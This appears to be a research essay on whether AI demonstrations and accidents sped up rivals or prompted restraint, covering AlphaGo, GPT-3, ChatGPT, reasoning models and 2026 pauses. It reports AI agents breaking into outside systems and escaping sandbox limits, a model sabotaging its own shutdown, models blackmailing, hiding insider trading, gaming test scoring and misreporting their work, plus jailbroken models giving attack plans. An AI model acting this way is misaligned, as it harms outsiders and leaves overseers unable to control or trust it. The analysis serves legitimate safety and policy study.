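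Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. A longer delay before deployment lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. They conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. A launch event for a finished product comes too late to provide this transparency, but a confidential report to rivals during development could provide it without attracting investors or new competitors.

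## What followed the best-known laboratory demonstrations

Several demonstrations since 2016 have left a record of how developers reacted to a rival's success, which formal models cannot show. The reactions are usually easy to date, but it is much harder to find out what a developer or government was already planning.

### AlphaGo and China's plan for AI

DeepMind built the program AlphaGo to play Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player, in all three games. DeepMind had described AlphaGo's method in the journal *Nature* before the match with Lee Sedol, but it did not release the program. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program used both to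 search through possible continuations.

The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Less than two months later, on 20 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The council wanted China to catch up with the United States by 2020 and become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

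The evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government and spoke anonymously to *The New York Times*. CNAS (2017) reports their view that the matches spurred Chinese politicians to invest. According to Quartz, they made the weaker claim that the defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Both accounts rely on the same interview, so neither confirms the other.

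China was already pursuing AI before the State Council issued its plan. The government had issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a country where AI conferences had become commonplace and investors were busy meeting chatbot start-ups. Six weeks before the State Council's plan, Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) described the army's plans for "intelligentized" warfare. Ke's defeat probably came too late to prompt the State Council's plan, because a plan that covers everything from voice recognition to deep-sea robots takes more than two months to write. Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the plan, could have had more influence.

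The investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, overtaking American start-ups for the first time. He presents this as a response to the government's plan, but the 2017 total includes more than six months of funding from before the plan appeared.

AlphaGo's influence on China therefore seems to have come mainly through national rivalry. The Chinese government had little interest in winning at Go, so it did not need DeepMind's methods. This partly supports the old fear that a striking result would draw in governments, though the State Council's plan was about industry and national power in general rather than AGI specifically. The State Council also wanted laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI's safety to be taking shape by 2025, but it showed no wish to develop AI slowly.

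### GPT-3 and the laboratories that copied it

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2 the year before. GPT-3 could often perform a new task when given a few examples in the user's request. OpenAI disclosed the model's design and training settings but did not release the weights, and it let selected developers use GPT-3 through its own servers. Four months earlier, its researchers had published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

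The GPT-3 paper caused little public excitement, and OpenAI published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at one or two per cent of their peak until 11 July. They peaked later that month, after people with early access had posted examples on Twitter, including software that GPT-3 had written.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, investigated how models like GPT-3 spread. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, writing case studies of nine models and consulting about 30 experts, more than half of whom had experience developing large language models. Seven of the nine, including GPT-3, met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10²³ arithmetic operations in training.

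DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it private for another year. Meta took 23 months to release OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, had also tried but could not get enough chips. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing power for GPT-3, including trial and error, while Meta spent about $6 million. Better chips, published know-how and free software each explain part of the saving.

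Cottier found that the main obstacles were the cost of computing power and a shortage of experienced engineers. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that sped developers up most, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but he thought they had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably making them bigger would improve them.

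Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling up language models by six months, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between one and 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", although Irving's colleagues had started building larger models before it appeared. A former Google engineer, however, thought that researchers had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising. Cottier could not tell how much of the effect came from the paper, how much from the excitement in July and how much from inside knowledge.

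He also estimated that GPT-3's published training settings saved EleutherAI about one month. On these figures, the news that scaling worked helped the richest rivals more than the details helped a poorer one. This supports the worry that proof of feasibility can speed up AI development even when the developer withholds the model.

Cottier warned that many of his estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten and that he was generalising from a few similar cases. At the low end of his range, GPT-3 hardly affected Google and DeepMind. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers always go as fast as they can, because in 2020 Google could afford to train a model like GPT-3 and had not done so. But Christiano and Kokotajlo made that claim about 2023 and 2025, when far fewer people doubted that scaling worked.

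After these demonstrations, developers showed caution by withholding information. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper about four months longer than necessary, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper about nine months longer, in both cases partly because of possible harms. He thought these delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. He also gave a 70% chance that the leading developers would publish less in future. In March 2023, OpenAI disclosed neither the size of its next major model, GPT-4, nor the computing power used to train it.

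### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Developers had been able to pay for similar models for months. OpenAI explained only briefly that it had trained the chatbot with human ratings, much as it had trained an earlier model. Competitors therefore learned little from the launch about how to build a chatbot, beyond the fact that the public wanted one.

Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto new AI products, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. Pichai also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company three years earlier. Business Insider reports that they approved plans to add more chatbot features to Google's search engine. By the end of January, Google had told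 one AI team to prioritise a response to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023).

Google's chatbot was already well advanced when ChatGPT was released. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying that Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line" anyway. He had an interest in making Google look nearly ready, but Google did open its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, which would have been difficult from scratch. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by a few months. It may have sped up Google's later models by more, because the company kept many of its people and chips on the problem.

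Pichai also said that Google's chatbot had not been good enough to release and still had many faults, but Google released it anyway. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team skips precautions when it sees that a rival is ahead, and Google's decision looks like a mild case of this. The faults that embarrassed Google over the next two years included historically inaccurate pictures and search results that advised people to eat glue, but these were far from catastrophic.

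Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, it announced a much larger investment, which the press reported as $10 billion. They had been discussing money well before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot cannot explain the whole sum. It also did not speed up GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. ChatGPT probably had a greater effect on investment in less established companies, because they could now point to its tens of millions of users when they asked for money.

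The chatbot was only one source of the attention. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, statements by prominent people in Silicon Valley and articles in *The New York Times*, and traced the hype to an interplay between these insiders and an excited press. The same coverage included reports of Google's alarm, so readers heard about a race as well as a product.

The public debate about AI risk also widened after ChatGPT's release, as MIRI observed. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed it the same month he set up xAI, a new competitor. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration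 on AI risk at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the British government founded an institute to test advanced models.

In this case, there is strong evidence that publicity sped up development through rivalry and money, but only weak evidence that it did so by showing what was technically feasible. Publicity also gave governments a reason to prepare, as its defenders had hoped, but Google reassigned staff within a month of the launch, while the summit took place 11 months after it.

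Three years later, OpenAI reacted to Google with similar alarm. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He put more resources into ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. One of the leading companies still moved resources when a rival impressed people, which seems to count against the view that they all race equally hard regardless. But Goldman describes a push to improve a product, and taking people off advertising does not show that OpenAI had been holding back on AGI. The new model that Altman promised for the following week must have been nearly finished before Gemini 3 came out.

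### o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, and it published graphs in which o1's scores on a mathematics exam rose with more training and more time to think. It kept the rest of the method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, so the release showed little more than that such a model was possible.

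DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Its researchers credited o1 with being the first to show the benefit of longer reasoning, so OpenAI's demonstration probably gave them some confidence in that approach.

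But DeepSeek was already working on reasoning before the o1 preview. Seven months earlier, in February 2024, it had published a paper on mathematical reasoning that included the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. The two companies may have been working on the idea independently, or both may have followed OpenAI. Only their internal plans from the summer of 2024 could show how much o1 changed their work.

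Any effect of demonstrations on investment is just as difficult to trace. Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) recall that by December 2024 OpenAI was "dazzling the world" with new products, including o1, and had just raised $6.6 billion. Newspapers had reported on that fundraising in August, before the public saw o1, though investors may have seen the model privately.

The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, because R1 made shareholders fear that cheaper training might reduce demand for chips. Yet within two weeks Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both announced plans to spend far more in 2025 than they had in 2024. If a newcomer's successful demonstration discouraged investment in the leading companies, the effect was brief.

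Altman called the new competitor invigorating and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward, and no leading laboratory slowed down. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app over the company's handling of personal data, not over how fast AI was improving.

The evidence on o1 mostly suggests that it influenced rivals by showing its approach was feasible, though there is real doubt about how much they needed the proof. R1's publication had a clearer technical effect, because anyone could then use the model and study its method. Within about a week, Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models, had started a project to rebuild the parts of R1's training process that DeepSeek had not released. Altman's and Trump's reactions are evidence of rivalry, though OpenAI could only bring forward releases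 it was already preparing.

### A result that its rival could not have copied

In all these cases, the dates alone don't establish that the demonstration caused what came next, and an example from 2026 shows how wrong that inference can be.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests models on simulated computer networks, including one on which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had expected rivals to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills.

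OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in response. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that OpenAI had completed initial development of the model, code-named "Spud", by late March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, this meant that pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, was over. By 7 April, Olson (2026) was writing in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that everything at OpenAI depended on Spud.

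Even a straightforward copy takes longer than the few weeks between these results. Cottier found that Meta's OPT-175B project took 78 days from its start to the end of training, and another four months to reach publication. When a rival matches a result in less time than it takes to train a model, it must already have been working towards that result. A longer gap, such as the seven months between GPT-3 and Gopher or the four between o1 and R1, is compatible with either copying or parallel work.

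The two results may have had a common cause. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend. Both companies had powerful chips, similar training methods and skilled researchers, so their similar progress is not surprising.

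The first result could still have affected smaller decisions. OpenAI might have released GPT-5.5 sooner, tested its cybersecurity skills more prominently or changed the last stages of its training, though nothing public shows that it did. A difference of one success in ten runs is too small to rank the two models. When AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. AISI ran these tests on small, undefended networks, so the scores don't show what either model could do against a well-protected company.

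Anthropic's forecast matters for the argument about restraint because a demonstration cannot speed up a rival by more than the developer's lead over it. Anthropic overestimated that lead despite knowing its own model well, so other laboratories may also misjudge how much their publicity helps rivals.

The early official reaction to Mythos Preview was cautious. Anthropic gave access to only about 40 organisations, and the White House urged it not to add more because of national security, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Axios. Officials were also considering a safety review for new models. A successful demonstration can therefore lead a government to prefer restraint when the demonstrated skill is obviously dangerous. By contrast, officials in Beijing took AlphaGo's strength at a board game mainly as a sign of what they lacked.

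### Accidents

Between July and November 2026, the leading laboratories interrupted the training of their own models, which none of them had done after AlphaGo, GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Several of these interruptions came after accidents.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause.

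During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. It has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

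These are the clearest cases of restraint in this history, because the company itself tied the September pause to a particular event. After an accident, a developer has a fault to repair, victims to inform and regulators to answer, whereas a demonstration gives it a success to build on. But the restraint was narrow, since OpenAI wanted to contain its agents and resumed training them once it thought it could. The accidents also did not oblige its competitors to stop. Eleven days is short compared with the six months by which Cottier thought GPT-3 had brought forward two rivals' work, although his figure is a rough guess about a different period.

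An accident can also serve as a demonstration. Agents that break into a real company have shown their ability more convincingly than any test score could, and a rival or an army may notice the skill more than the failure. No public evidence shows that the break-in led anyone to build such agents faster, but outsiders would find such an effect hard to detect because the laboratories were already racing to develop agents.

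Ordinary failures do not seem to produce much restraint. The AI summaries in Google's search results gave dangerous advice and drew ridicule in 2024, but in late 2025 Google released Gemini 3 to a huge audience on its first day. The accidents of 2026 were different because the agents harmed outsiders and got past their developer's controls.

### Restraint without an accident

Progress in AI also prompted calls for restraint in the same months. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories in one version, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They did not mention the break-in. Their stated reason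 was that companies believed they were close to automating that research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control it.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for an immediate pause. They said that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Many signatories were building the most advanced systems themselves, so outsiders could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

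On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This was two months after OpenAI's first accident and eight days before its second, so the executives may have had both the break-in and the speed of progress in mind.

Amodei announced the longest interruption on 30 November, postponing the pretraining of Anthropic's next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the delay "was not caused by any safety incidents", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before it trained a more capable model. It had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller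 research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time.

If his explanation is accurate, fear of what the next model could do held up training for longer than either of OpenAI's accidents did. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a weakness in the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), experts thought exploiting it would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. People responded to the models' success as they would to an accident.

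Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look careful. It had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports two other events that day which could have raised the price: a favourable broker rating and Anthropic's addition to a major share index. Investors may also welcome a pause because each new model costs more to train than the last. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking rules that large companies could afford and start-ups could not. These commercial reasons don't show that the safety reasons were false, but they make the pause weaker evidence that fear alone can restrain a company.

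Accidents have led to quicker and more specific restraint than successes have. But all the pauses of 2026 came when laboratories already believed their models were becoming dangerous, so an accident with a weaker model might not have led to a pause. The comparison also covers very few events at two companies, and the accidents and advances came so close together that either could have contributed to any later decision.

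Governments moved more slowly than the companies. Several laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. In new proposals on 30 November, Amodei asked for laws that would let the government block training or releases, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Bletchley Park summit came 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, so it is too early to conclude that the accidents influenced governments less than that launch did.

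## Demonstrations and measurements made to warn

People who fear AI also stage demonstrations, hoping to worry their audiences. These demonstrations can attract AI developers too, so the case for them depends on whether they actually warn anyone.

### The AI-box experiments

Around 2002, people who discussed advanced AI online often suggested keeping it in a sealed computer, where it could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI would persuade them to release it. When someone replied that no words could persuade him, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the "gatekeeper", had to talk to him for at least two hours in a private chat channel, but could refuse to release him for any reason. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him.

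He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. He then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI. The gatekeeper may be as illogical or stubborn as he likes.

Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, because Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read the conversation and decide that they would have resisted.

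If an ordinary human can persuade a determined gatekeeper, a much more intelligent AI should find it easier. A loss for Yudkowsky would be much weaker evidence, because the AI might succeed where he failed. The argument depends on the gatekeeper being determined, but one later opponent wrote that he had not cared about the stakes and had mainly wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win. After the first two games, Yudkowsky played three more for more money, winning one and losing two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

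Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the players were volunteers. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A reader, Hal Finney, suggested that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could judge how firmly he had made up his mind. That would have made a win more convincing without revealing the conversation.

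The games taught nobody how to build AI, so they served as a warning with little risk of speeding up its development. If the players told the truth, the games showed that at least one person could be talked into opening the box. They could not show how often a real AI would succeed against trained staff.

### Showing lawmakers what AI can do

Campaigners can now use real AI systems to demonstrate risks. In February 2025, teams from 14 universities showed AI tools to congressional staff and one congressman, Bill Foster, in a House office building. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), the tools designed viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. One team, from an AI safety group at MIT, presented automated telephone attacks that could deceive people on a large scale and an example of strategic deception by a model, according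 to MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI*.

A larger audience saw a demonstration in April 2026, when NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, held a closed session for House members. It showed them "abliterated" models, which are altered to remove their ability to refuse requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to a Politico article reprinted in the committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

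NCITE returned in September with seven laptop stations. A model gave one group of staffers a plan for a terrorist attack. One of them then asked whether he should carry it out, and the reply was yes. NCITE (2026) reports that no abliterated model existed in 2023 and that people can now download more than 5,000 for free.

AI companies learn little from such a session, since anyone can already get the models. The main danger is an attention hazard, because a would-be attacker may learn from news coverage that the models exist. The organisers of the April session hid the models' names, which helps a little, though a determined person could search for others.

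CivAI is a Californian non-profit that teaches the public about AI through live software. It puts its demonstrations of deepfakes and phishing online but keeps the more dangerous ones, about biological risks, for private audiences, according to the wiki article *CivAI*. Its founders also avoid recommending particular laws to legislators. One of them told Pluribus News that he wanted policy to reflect the technology as it is now (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*). Not recommending laws probably makes the group easier to trust, but it leaves legislators free to conclude that their country needs more powerful AI.

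### Whether the showings change minds

The hosts of these events have published encouraging reactions. Congressman Don Bacon first learnt of abliterated models at NCITE's September session. Pedro Allende, a senior homeland security official, said that for a member of Congress, typing in an attack and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable". But the hosts chose which reactions to quote, and they had reason to report success. They published no survey of viewers' beliefs before and after, and no comparison with members who stayed away.

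Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of whether live AI demonstrations change lawmakers' beliefs or votes. The closest studies use written material or address a different question.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are large for such a short exposure, but people were reporting their own change of mind immediately afterwards, when it is easy to guess the answer the researcher hopes for.

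*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a stronger design. It surveyed people before and after they received randomly assigned briefing packets about AI risks. The packets differed in the technology they covered and in whether they described it in human terms. Random assignment separates the effect of the wording from what readers already believed, but the study did not test demonstrations. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to AI and jobs among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They also tracked who signed real petitions on Change.org, which takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

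An experiment with more than 1,500 workers casts some doubt on the idea that first-hand experience of AI changes people's views about it. Researchers randomly gave each worker a human or an AI "boss" to assign tasks. Having an AI boss affected how well people worked, but not whether they wanted governments to use AI in public decisions. Reading information about the technology did change their attitudes. The result may not apply to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, since being managed by software is much less alarming than watching it plan a bombing.

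The organisers of a demonstration in Congress could test its effect properly by inviting a random half of the offices now and the rest six months later, then comparing how many members in each half had sponsored a relevant bill. Even this test would miss a small effect. With 200 offices in each half, and 30% of members ready to sponsor the bill anyway, it could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 44%. ChatGPT has already made the public more aware of AI risk, so a demonstration may now add less than it would have in 2021.

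Audiences do not always draw the lesson the demonstrator intended. Michael Littman, a computer scientist answering Kruel's questions for LessWrong in 2011, said his group used robots to show off its learning algorithms because lay people found a robot easier to follow than equations. After every demonstration, someone asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He found that the question ended any useful discussion of the research. An audience could similarly mistake a demonstration meant as a warning for a sales pitch.

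Warnings can also divide people. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post, argues that frightening behaviour by deployed systems is welcome because it can win over sceptics. Its main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023. The post says that two sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the podcaster Russ Roberts, became more concerned around then. It also warns that half of the American public became more doubtful about man-made climate change as the evidence for it grew. Two individual cases and an analogy with climate change are weak evidence in either direction.

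### The AI Village and tests of misbehaviour

The AI Village lets the public watch AI agents for weeks instead of minutes. Sage, a non-profit, has run it since April 2025, after Kokotajlo proposed something similar. Models from competing companies each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue a common goal. Their first task was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in a month.

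Viewers of the Village see the agents get stuck, misread web pages and report work they have not done. That makes it more informative than a launch event, where the company chooses which results to show. As with any honest demonstration, there is a risk that a legislator who watches for an hour will leave reassured.

The agents can also bother people who never agreed to take part. On Christmas Day 2025, when their goal was to perform random acts of kindness, one of them sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious, and Sage then told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

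Other groups publish tests of whether models misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which researchers told a model to manage a stock portfolio, pressured it to improve its results, and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager. In another invented scenario, a model learned from emails that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him.

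In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether models would let someone shut them down. It gave each model simple mathematics problems and warned it after the third that asking for the next would shut down the computer. Even when told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in seven runs out of 100, while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that some OpenAI models "really don't want to be shutdown", which is a strong summary of a 7% rate.

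The reason for the models' behaviour is also unclear. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and suspected that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. The models complied when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. Palisade later found some resistance even with clearer instructions, so confusion may not fully explain the behaviour.

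*Lessons from a Chimp* compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in their subjects, and it recommends clearer theories and proper control conditions. If a warning turns out to rest on a badly worded prompt, people could be less willing to believe the next one. Still, results like these give AI developers little help, since no company wants to sell a model that blackmails its customers.

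### METR's time-horizon chart

Measurements of ability help builders more, and the best known comes from METR. Its chart plots each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes.

To calculate it, METR times people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs the models on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

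*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 0.86. The model then succeeds on about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. For 80% reliability, the tasks can take a person no more than about 24 minutes. METR's first paper on the method, in March 2025, likewise found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

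The horizons have grown quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, gave horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". According to the January data, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019.

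In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The uncertainty was already large when METR first measured Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the code. It found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers on a sample of real problems. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without further work.

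Other people often leave out these warnings when they use the chart. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in *2026: This is AGI* that if readers were to bet on one exponential curve, it should be agents' performance on long tasks. Sequoia extended METR's trend to predict that agents would reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028, although the usual horizon is the length of task that agents complete only half the time. The following month, MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

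AI companies use METR's findings too. OpenAI included them in the safety report it published with GPT-5. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic used the trend to suggest that in 2027 AI might manage tasks that take a person weeks. Anthropic was describing a danger, but a customer could read the same sentence as a product forecast.

### Advertising or a target

Sequoia's article shows that investors use METR's chart as advertising, but not that the chart caused any investment. By 2026 investors could also look at AI companies' revenue and try the models themselves, so the chart may have changed few of their decisions. It probably matters more to people who don't follow the industry closely, including officials and journalists, and these are the people METR's supporters want to warn.

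A measurement becomes a target when developers work to raise the score itself. Developers already want agents that can finish long software tasks, because customers pay for them, so a developer can raise its time horizon without thinking about METR. METR keeps many of its tasks private, and there is no public evidence that a developer has trained on them.

Outside evidence suggests that the growth is mostly real. AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months on its own cybersecurity tasks, which training for METR's tasks could hardly explain. That growth is slower than METR's January estimate but still fast.

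Models can also cheat without help from their developers. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but catching all of them will become harder as models get better at hiding what they do.

So far, METR's chart therefore looks more like advertising than a target. Kokotajlo's defence of publishing what companies already know still applies to the chart, since companies can measure their own models.

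### The hazards of publishing evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends showing policymakers alarming behaviour through videos or interactive demonstrations, accompanied by test results as evidence of rigour. Its authors include Christiano, Kokotajlo and researchers at the leading laboratories. The paper also identifies four hazards in running such tests and publishing the results.

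Evaluations can spread dangerous abilities. A government may pay for a new weapon after a result shows that it can work. The test questions can serve as training data, and criminals can also use the methods that bring out a model's hidden abilities. Researchers who train a dangerous model to study it may create something worse than anything before it. Shevlane and colleagues compare the most inventive work of this kind to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. NCITE avoided creating a new dangerous model by using ones that other people had already altered, and CivAI limits the other risks by keeping its biological demonstrations private.

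Results can also increase competition. A company that sees a rival's scores before a launch may rush out its own product and spend less time on safety, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other promptly about unexpected misbehaviour, but report dangerous abilities only when a model passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until release. METR's chart gives much more detail than this kind of reporting would. But with a threshold, the public wouldn't see the trend until a model crossed it, and a steady trend is the main thing that gives governments time to prepare.

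Developers may also train models to pass the tests without making the models safer, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Even if nobody does this deliberately, test questions can end up in the text that models learn from. Shevlane and colleagues recommend keeping some tests private, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for evaluators to keep their materials secure so that developers cannot game them. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, as they had to trust Yudkowsky when he kept his conversations private. Independent auditors could see the private tests and vouch for them, but somebody would have to choose the auditors.

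The last hazard is harm during the test itself, though evaluators have worried mostly about what readers might do with their results. While evaluating GPT-4, Christiano's group used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The AI Village's unwanted emails did similarly little harm. Agents taking a test did far more damage when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the most serious accident so far.

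### Whether warnings are hype

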